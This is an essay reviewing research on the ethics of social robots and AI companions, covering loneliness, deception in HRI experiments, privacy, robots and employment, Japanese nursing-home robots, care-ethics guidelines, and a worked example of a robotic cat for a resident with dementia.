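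Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Someone who has just moved to a new town, for example, may be both lonely and glad to have a chatbot to talk to. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that followed more than 2,000 people over 12 months. Such a study can help show which change came first, but it can't rule out every other cause, so the newspaper's headline claim that talking to a chatbot will make people lonelier goes too far.

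Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16). People who took the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

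This is good evidence of a causal effect, but not of the one de Graaf predicted. 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and during the break some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. A machine can apparently reduce human contact by being useful, even if it isn't designed to seem like a friend. If that also holds for robots, removing their faces and friendly voices would not solve the problem. However, participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a special effort to see people. Two weeks is also too short to show whether social skills decline.

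Most people who use AI companions seem to prefer human company. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, a survey of American users, 59% said they would rather talk to friends or family than to the AI, 27% valued the two equally, and 11% preferred the AI. The 11% are the ones to worry about, although some of them might otherwise have no one to talk to.

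### Deception in the laboratory

Researchers who study these questions often deceive their participants too. Wullenkord and Eyssel explain that researchers often consider some deception necessary because participants would react differently if they knew everything about an experiment. The usual method in HRI is the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden operator controls the robot. This lets researchers find out how people would respond to a robot before anyone has built one that can do the job alone.

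The participant mistakes a person for a machine, whereas the widower might take a machine for a friend. Wullenkord and Eyssel warn that participants may be embarrassed when they find out. Someone might swear at the robot or tell it about a divorce, for example, and then learn that a graduate student was listening. Explaining the deception afterwards corrects the false belief, but the student has still heard what the participant said.

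Participants did not seem to mind a milder deception. Marynel Vázquez and colleagues had 24 students play a whack-a-mole game in which a robot sometimes misreported the winner to even out the scores. Learning about this did not make the students less willing to play again, and they were more accepting of lies from that robot than from robots in general. But a rigged game exposes very little about the player, so the result does not show that people would be as accepting of deception in studies that invite them to confide.

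### What people tell robots

Outside the laboratory, a company may be listening through the robot without the user's knowledge. Wullenkord and Eyssel mostly ask questions about privacy, including who gets access to which data and whether people know what a robot will collect. They also raise hacking and the recording of passers-by who never agreed to it. They offer few answers and refer readers to work on big data.

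The communication researcher Judee Burgoon distinguishes several kinds of privacy, including psychological and informational privacy. Psychological privacy is control over one's thoughts and whom to share them with. Informational privacy is control over data about oneself, including data that others gather unnoticed. A person can lose informational privacy while keeping psychological privacy. For example, a woman may choose to tell her robot about an illness without knowing that the robot sends the conversation to a server.

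Robots can encourage such confidences. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Between two people this exchange is fair because each has a secret to keep for the other, but the robot has nothing to lose. Berzuk and colleagues also mention Boxie, a small robot from MIT that got a lot of personal information from people because they found it "adorable and unthreatening". They cite research showing that children tell robots secrets they would keep from an adult.

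Confiding in a machine can also help. In one experiment, researchers put people in a bad mood and had them either talk to a robot or write their feelings down. Those who felt worst benefited more from talking to the robot. People already confide in chatbots. In a survey across 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of respondents had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. YouGov (2026) found that 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot.

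Designers could protect these confidences by having a robot store its data locally and stay offline. That may make the robot less useful, since one that remembers more can recognise faces better and make better suggestions. Letting users choose the settings seems a reasonable compromise, but Berzuk and colleagues point out that people's decisions about their data often don't match their stated preferences. Some users also have little choice. A parent who wants a therapy robot for an autistic child may have to accept the company's terms or do without the robot. And people could condemn the housekeeper's secret recording only because they had learned about it from the story, while the guests in the rented home had no way of knowing about it.

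## What does the review say about jobs and care, and what should designers do?

Wullenkord and Eyssel discuss the fear that robots will take jobs and cite two groups of economists, one studying the United States and the other Germany, but don't report what either group found. The groups used almost the same method and reached different results.

### Industrial robots and jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated that one more robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. According to MIT Sloan, that amounts to about 400,000 lost jobs.

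Nobody counts robots town by town, so the economists estimated each area's exposure. For each industry, they multiplied the number of robots it had added nationally per thousand workers by its share of local jobs, then added up the results. If carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers and carmaking provides a fifth of a county's jobs, carmaking contributes 20 robots per thousand workers to that county's exposure. The economists then compared employment in more and less exposed areas.

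Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, did the same for 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. A booming industry might hire workers and buy robots at the same time, so they predicted German robot purchases from those of the same industries in other rich countries. They estimated that each robot led to a loss of 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of two jobs elsewhere, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Total employment barely changed. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level in the model that produced them, although the manufacturing loss is clearer in some of their other models.

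The method can't explain why the countries differ. A lack of robots in Germany can't either, because Germany had many more per worker than the United States. Dauth and colleagues found that German robots displaced about half as many workers as American ones, and that new service jobs made up for the loss. Displacement was worst in regions with weak unions, so labour institutions may partly explain the difference between the countries. Many German factory workers kept their employer and moved to better-paid tasks. Displacement mainly hurt young people, who started in services because fewer factory jobs were open, and workers who had to leave their plant and earned less afterwards.

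Newer reviews are closer to the German result. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found almost no overall effect on employment, but they found harm in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, in *Robots and Wages*, used 2,143 estimates from 53 papers and found an overall effect on wages close to zero. Even when the average effect is near zero, some workers, such as machine operators, can lose wages they never recover. Most of these studies cover factory robots that weld, paint and pack, so they are weak evidence about robots that greet hotel guests or keep people company.

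### Fearing for jobs and using the robot anyway

Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, asked 341 people about robots in places such as hotels and restaurants. Respondents watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, chatting with people at a Swiss business school while someone controlled it from a tablet. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers calculated how well each ethical issue predicted whether people would use such a robot.

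| Issue | Mean rating | Effect on intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Job replacement | 5.25 | None found |
| Privacy and data protection | 5.09 | −0.178 |
| Responsibility | 4.62 | 0.079 |
| Trust and safety | 4.43 | 0.380 |
| Social cues | 3.90 | 0.325 |
| Autonomy | 3.46 | None found |

Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues conclude that replacement is the most important ethical issue, but their question doesn't quite measure importance. Several of their scales were unreliable, so they dropped items, and the replacement measure then covered only whether robots will cut employment. People can expect job losses without minding them, or worry a lot about losses they think unlikely. The effect of social cues is also less surprising than it sounds. Respondents scored high on social cues if they wanted robots to be human-like, and such people will naturally be keener to use one.

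The lack of a link between replacement and use is more interesting. Refusing to talk to a robot receptionist won't save the human receptionist's job, so a guest may use the robot and still want the law to protect the receptionist. If so, a company can't treat customers' willingness to use the robot as evidence that nobody objects. This supports Wullenkord and Eyssel's view that acceptance matters less ethically than people's concrete fears.

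### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

In 2020 Wullenkord and Eyssel thought robots were not advanced enough to replace people in therapy and care. Japan is the best place to test this, because its nursing homes adopted robots early. In 2017, 26% of them used some kind of robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). Most of these robots don't resemble carers. Monitoring robots, which detect when a resident has got out of bed or fallen, were in 14.9% of homes, and robots that help staff lift people were in 7.7%. Only 2.8% had communication robots for comfort and company.

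*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that staff in homes with robots shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks, and that these homes restrained residents less often. I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention* reports that the sample was 265 homes that answered surveys in 2020 and 2022, and that fewer staff quit, mainly in homes that used monitoring robots. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 26% drop in pressure ulcers, which bedridden people develop when nobody turns them often enough. It also reports more care workers and nurses overall, but 3% fewer full-time care workers.

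Homes that buy robots may be better run, and good managers also keep their staff. In a newer study, Eggleston, Iizuka, Lee and Xi try to separate the effect of robots from that of good management by using an instrumental variable, which makes some homes more likely to buy robots but has no other influence on staffing. A local subsidy might be one example. Stanford University (2026) reports that robot adoption was associated with 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall. All of the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are flexible and often part-time.

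The 26% estimate calls for some caution because a simple comparison in the World Economic Forum article found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. Instrumental-variable estimates can be imprecise, and they apply to homes that bought robots because of the instrument. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), presents the findings as lessons from the early spread of care robots, so they may not hold for newer machines.

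Still, these studies show no sign of robots replacing carers, perhaps partly because Japanese homes can't find enough carers. A home with plenty of applicants and a shrinking budget might use the same bed sensors to run the night shift with fewer people. Too few communication robots are in use to tell from these studies whether companion robots would take over the work of keeping residents company.

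### What can go wrong in care

Wullenkord and Eyssel use Körtner's list of six concerns about robots that look after older people. Deception means that the user forms false ideas about what the robot can think or feel. Dignity suffers when carers treat adults like children, for example by giving someone with dementia the seal robot Paro as a toy. Robots could isolate people by replacing all their human contact. People who depend on care may give up privacy to get help and security. Safety is a greater problem for people who are unsteady on their feet, because a robot could knock them over. Vulnerability means that a person with reduced cognitive abilities may be unable to consent to dealing with a robot.

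The Japanese evidence is relevant to several of these issues. Monitoring robots improved staff retention the most, but they work by watching residents, so they help staff but take away some of residents' privacy. Residents were also restrained less, which is a clear gain for their dignity. On safety, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report in a research brief that homes with mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities, had more falls. This may be because residents who used to stay in their chairs were now walking.

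None of the six concerns is about fairness, such as whether only wealthy homes can afford a good robot. In *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021) collected 26 ethical issues from 56 publications and sorted them into well-being, care and justice. They included publications that merely mentioned an issue, so their tally reflects what scholars discuss rather than what harms patients.

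Wullenkord and Eyssel also report Laurel Riek and Don Howard's warning that researchers usually take the robot away when a study ends. The patient may then lose every benefit it brought and end up worse off than before. Riek and Howard expect people to bond with a care robot whatever its shape, particularly if they see few other people. A research team can count a three-month trial as a success because residents became attached to the robot, and then take it away from them. The obvious remedy is to decide before the trial who will keep the robot and who will repair it.

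### Putting the guidelines to use

Wullenkord and Eyssel point designers to very different kinds of guidelines. The most general are Kitchener's five principles: beneficence (do good), nonmaleficence (do no harm), justice (be fair), autonomy (respect people's freedom to choose) and fidelity (be honest and loyal). They work best as a checklist for finding conflicts. A fall detector in the bathroom may do an old man good, but if he doesn't want it there, installing it overrides his choice. The principles help a designer notice this conflict, but none of them ranks above the others.

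Riek and Howard's fifteen principles are closer to engineering. Under these principles, robots should be predictable, their programming should have "maximal, reasonable transparency", and their shapes and behaviour should not be racist, sexist or ableist. A team can check a prototype against rules like these. But designers must also always respect people's emotional needs, which is hard to do when a resident needs company and the robot can only imitate it.

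MEESTAR, a model first developed for technology in elderly care, is a procedure in which everyone with a stake in a device evaluates it morally during development, and the developers use the results. For example, an engineer might show a camera-based bed monitor to residents, relatives and night staff. The residents object to the camera, the staff say they only need to know whether someone has got up, and the engineer replaces the camera with a pressure mat. The engineer could have learned to respect privacy from a code of ethics, but needed the night staff to explain that a mat would be enough.

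A similar tool, the ethics canvas, is a form on which people write down who a technology affects and where conflicts may arise. In *Who Owns The Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues used a version for social robots with 22 people at three events in Cambridge: six visitors to a science festival, twelve people attending a conference for women in computer science, and four humanities researchers. The participants considered robots that coach people in mental wellbeing, and worried more about psychological and emotional harm than about physical injury. One said that someone who had received support from a robot would be disappointed to have to explain again who they were.

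Axelsson and colleagues turned the answers into four questions for designers: whether the robot is safe and how we can know, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and the data, and why anyone should use a robot at all. Robotics companies are least likely to ask the last question. But 16 of the 22 participants had only seen a video, and the workshops didn't change the robot. Participatory design, which involves future users and others affected from the start, would have to let their answers change it.

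Wullenkord and Eyssel's own advice is brief. Before deploying a robot, designers should define specific use cases, take account of different users' needs, for instance through participatory design, and consider short- and long-term effects on the group in question. They should also consult the guidelines written for that group. This advice is sensible but thin. Wullenkord and Eyssel don't say what a designer should do when users want something that is likely to harm them later.

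### Can programmers build ethics into the robot?

Some researchers have tried to write algorithms that let a robot decide in morally difficult situations. Wullenkord and Eyssel end their discussion of this work with two critics, McBride and Hoffman, who see an "immense gap" between how humans and robots deal with ethical situations. They think a robot can make ethical decisions only in simple environments, while people cope with much more complicated ones. A programmer can write a rule that the robot must remind a patient to take her pills, but it's much harder to write one that covers a morning when she has just heard that her sister died.

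McBride and Hoffman therefore suggest that humans and robots should communicate about ethics and work out new guidelines together. Wullenkord and Eyssel think machine learning might make this possible, since engineers use it for tasks too complex to program by hand. Language models have since made such conversations much easier. But a robot that can discuss bereavement sensibly when asked might still read out the pill reminder, because nothing prompted it to connect the reminder with the bereavement. Despite the objection, rules are still useful for many purposes, such as limiting how hard a robot may grip.

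### The case for psychology

Eyssel set out an experimental psychological perspective on social robotics in an earlier article, from 2017, and her experiments on robots' hair and body shape are examples of the method. Wullenkord and Eyssel do not argue at length for psychology in the review.

Boch and Thomas argue in *Human-robot dynamics* that many ethical objections to social robots are predictions about people, for instance that users will grow dependent or that children who hit robots will become more cruel to animals. Philosophers can explain why these outcomes would be bad, but only empirical research can show whether they happen. They complain that much of the debate about robot relationships is still philosophical, and they want randomised trials that follow people over long periods with validated measures of wellbeing and social skills.

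Boch (2025) adds in a later dissertation, *From Pixels to Principles*, that official texts such as the EU's AI Act mention psychological risks without defining psychological harm precisely. That is a strong argument for involving psychologists, because a regulator can't enforce a ban on harm that no one knows how to measure.

Boch and Thomas also turn the research into design advice under three headings. Personalisation means letting users adjust the robot and involving a range of people in its design. Transparency means the robot repeatedly states its limits in plain words. Safeguards include limits on how much emotion the robot displays and how long people may use it.

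Some of this advice conflicts with the rest. Boch and Thomas recommend feminised robots for social tasks because, they say, people like them more, though experiments on robot gender give little support to that claim. A few pages later they recommend robots without gender, to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. They also want robots to display feelings to engage users, but to limit these displays because users may become dependent. These conflicts seem to come from their assumption that accepting a robot means having a good experience with it, and so fits the aims of ethical design. Acceptance can conflict with ethics, since people may find it hardest to give up the robot they like best.

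### A robotic cat for Ruth

Suppose Ruth, who has dementia, becomes agitated most evenings, and her care home is thinking of buying robotic cats that purr when stroked. The home can test beneficence by checking whether the cats calm residents better than a soft toy would. Researchers could randomly give some residents a working cat and others the same cat switched off, then count the evenings on which each resident becomes distressed. If the two groups do equally well, the home can save its money. Staff would know which cats purr, so outsiders who don't know should score the residents' distress, perhaps from silent video, although filming raises the privacy problem again.

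Testing Körtner's concern about isolation would take a different experiment. The home would have to give robot cats to whole wards, because a nurse who sees that Ruth is content may spend the time with the man in the next room instead. Researchers could then record how many minutes of human company each resident gets, with and without the cats, for at least six months, since residents and staff may behave differently while the cats are new. Residents could end up with more human company or less. In Japan, robots seem to have freed staff for personal care, but those robots didn't provide company.

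To apply nonmaleficence, researchers could compare Ruth's evenings before the cat arrives with those after it leaves, but taking the cat away could cause the harm they are trying to detect. It would be safer to let some residents keep their cats and withdraw the others gradually, with a promise to return a cat to anyone who becomes distressed.

Now suppose the cats prevent a third of the bad evenings, but residents on those wards get ten minutes less human company a day. More experiments could make both numbers more precise, but the home would still have to decide whether the calmer evenings are worth the lost company. Some objections don't depend on these numbers. If Ruth believes the cat is alive, people who think it wrong to foster false beliefs will object however well she sleeps. Boch and Thomas would have a robot regularly remind its user that it is a robot. Researchers could test whether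 these reminders upset Ruth or whether she forgets them at once. If they upset her, the home would still have to choose between keeping her comfortable and being honest with her.

A procedure like MEESTAR at least brings the people concerned together to make that choice, but they don't take part on equal terms. The manager may hope to save on staff, Ruth's daughter may feel guilty about visiting rarely, and Ruth may no longer be able to follow the discussion. The best time to ask Ruth would have been soon after the diagnosis, when she could still say whether she would want a cat that wasn't real.
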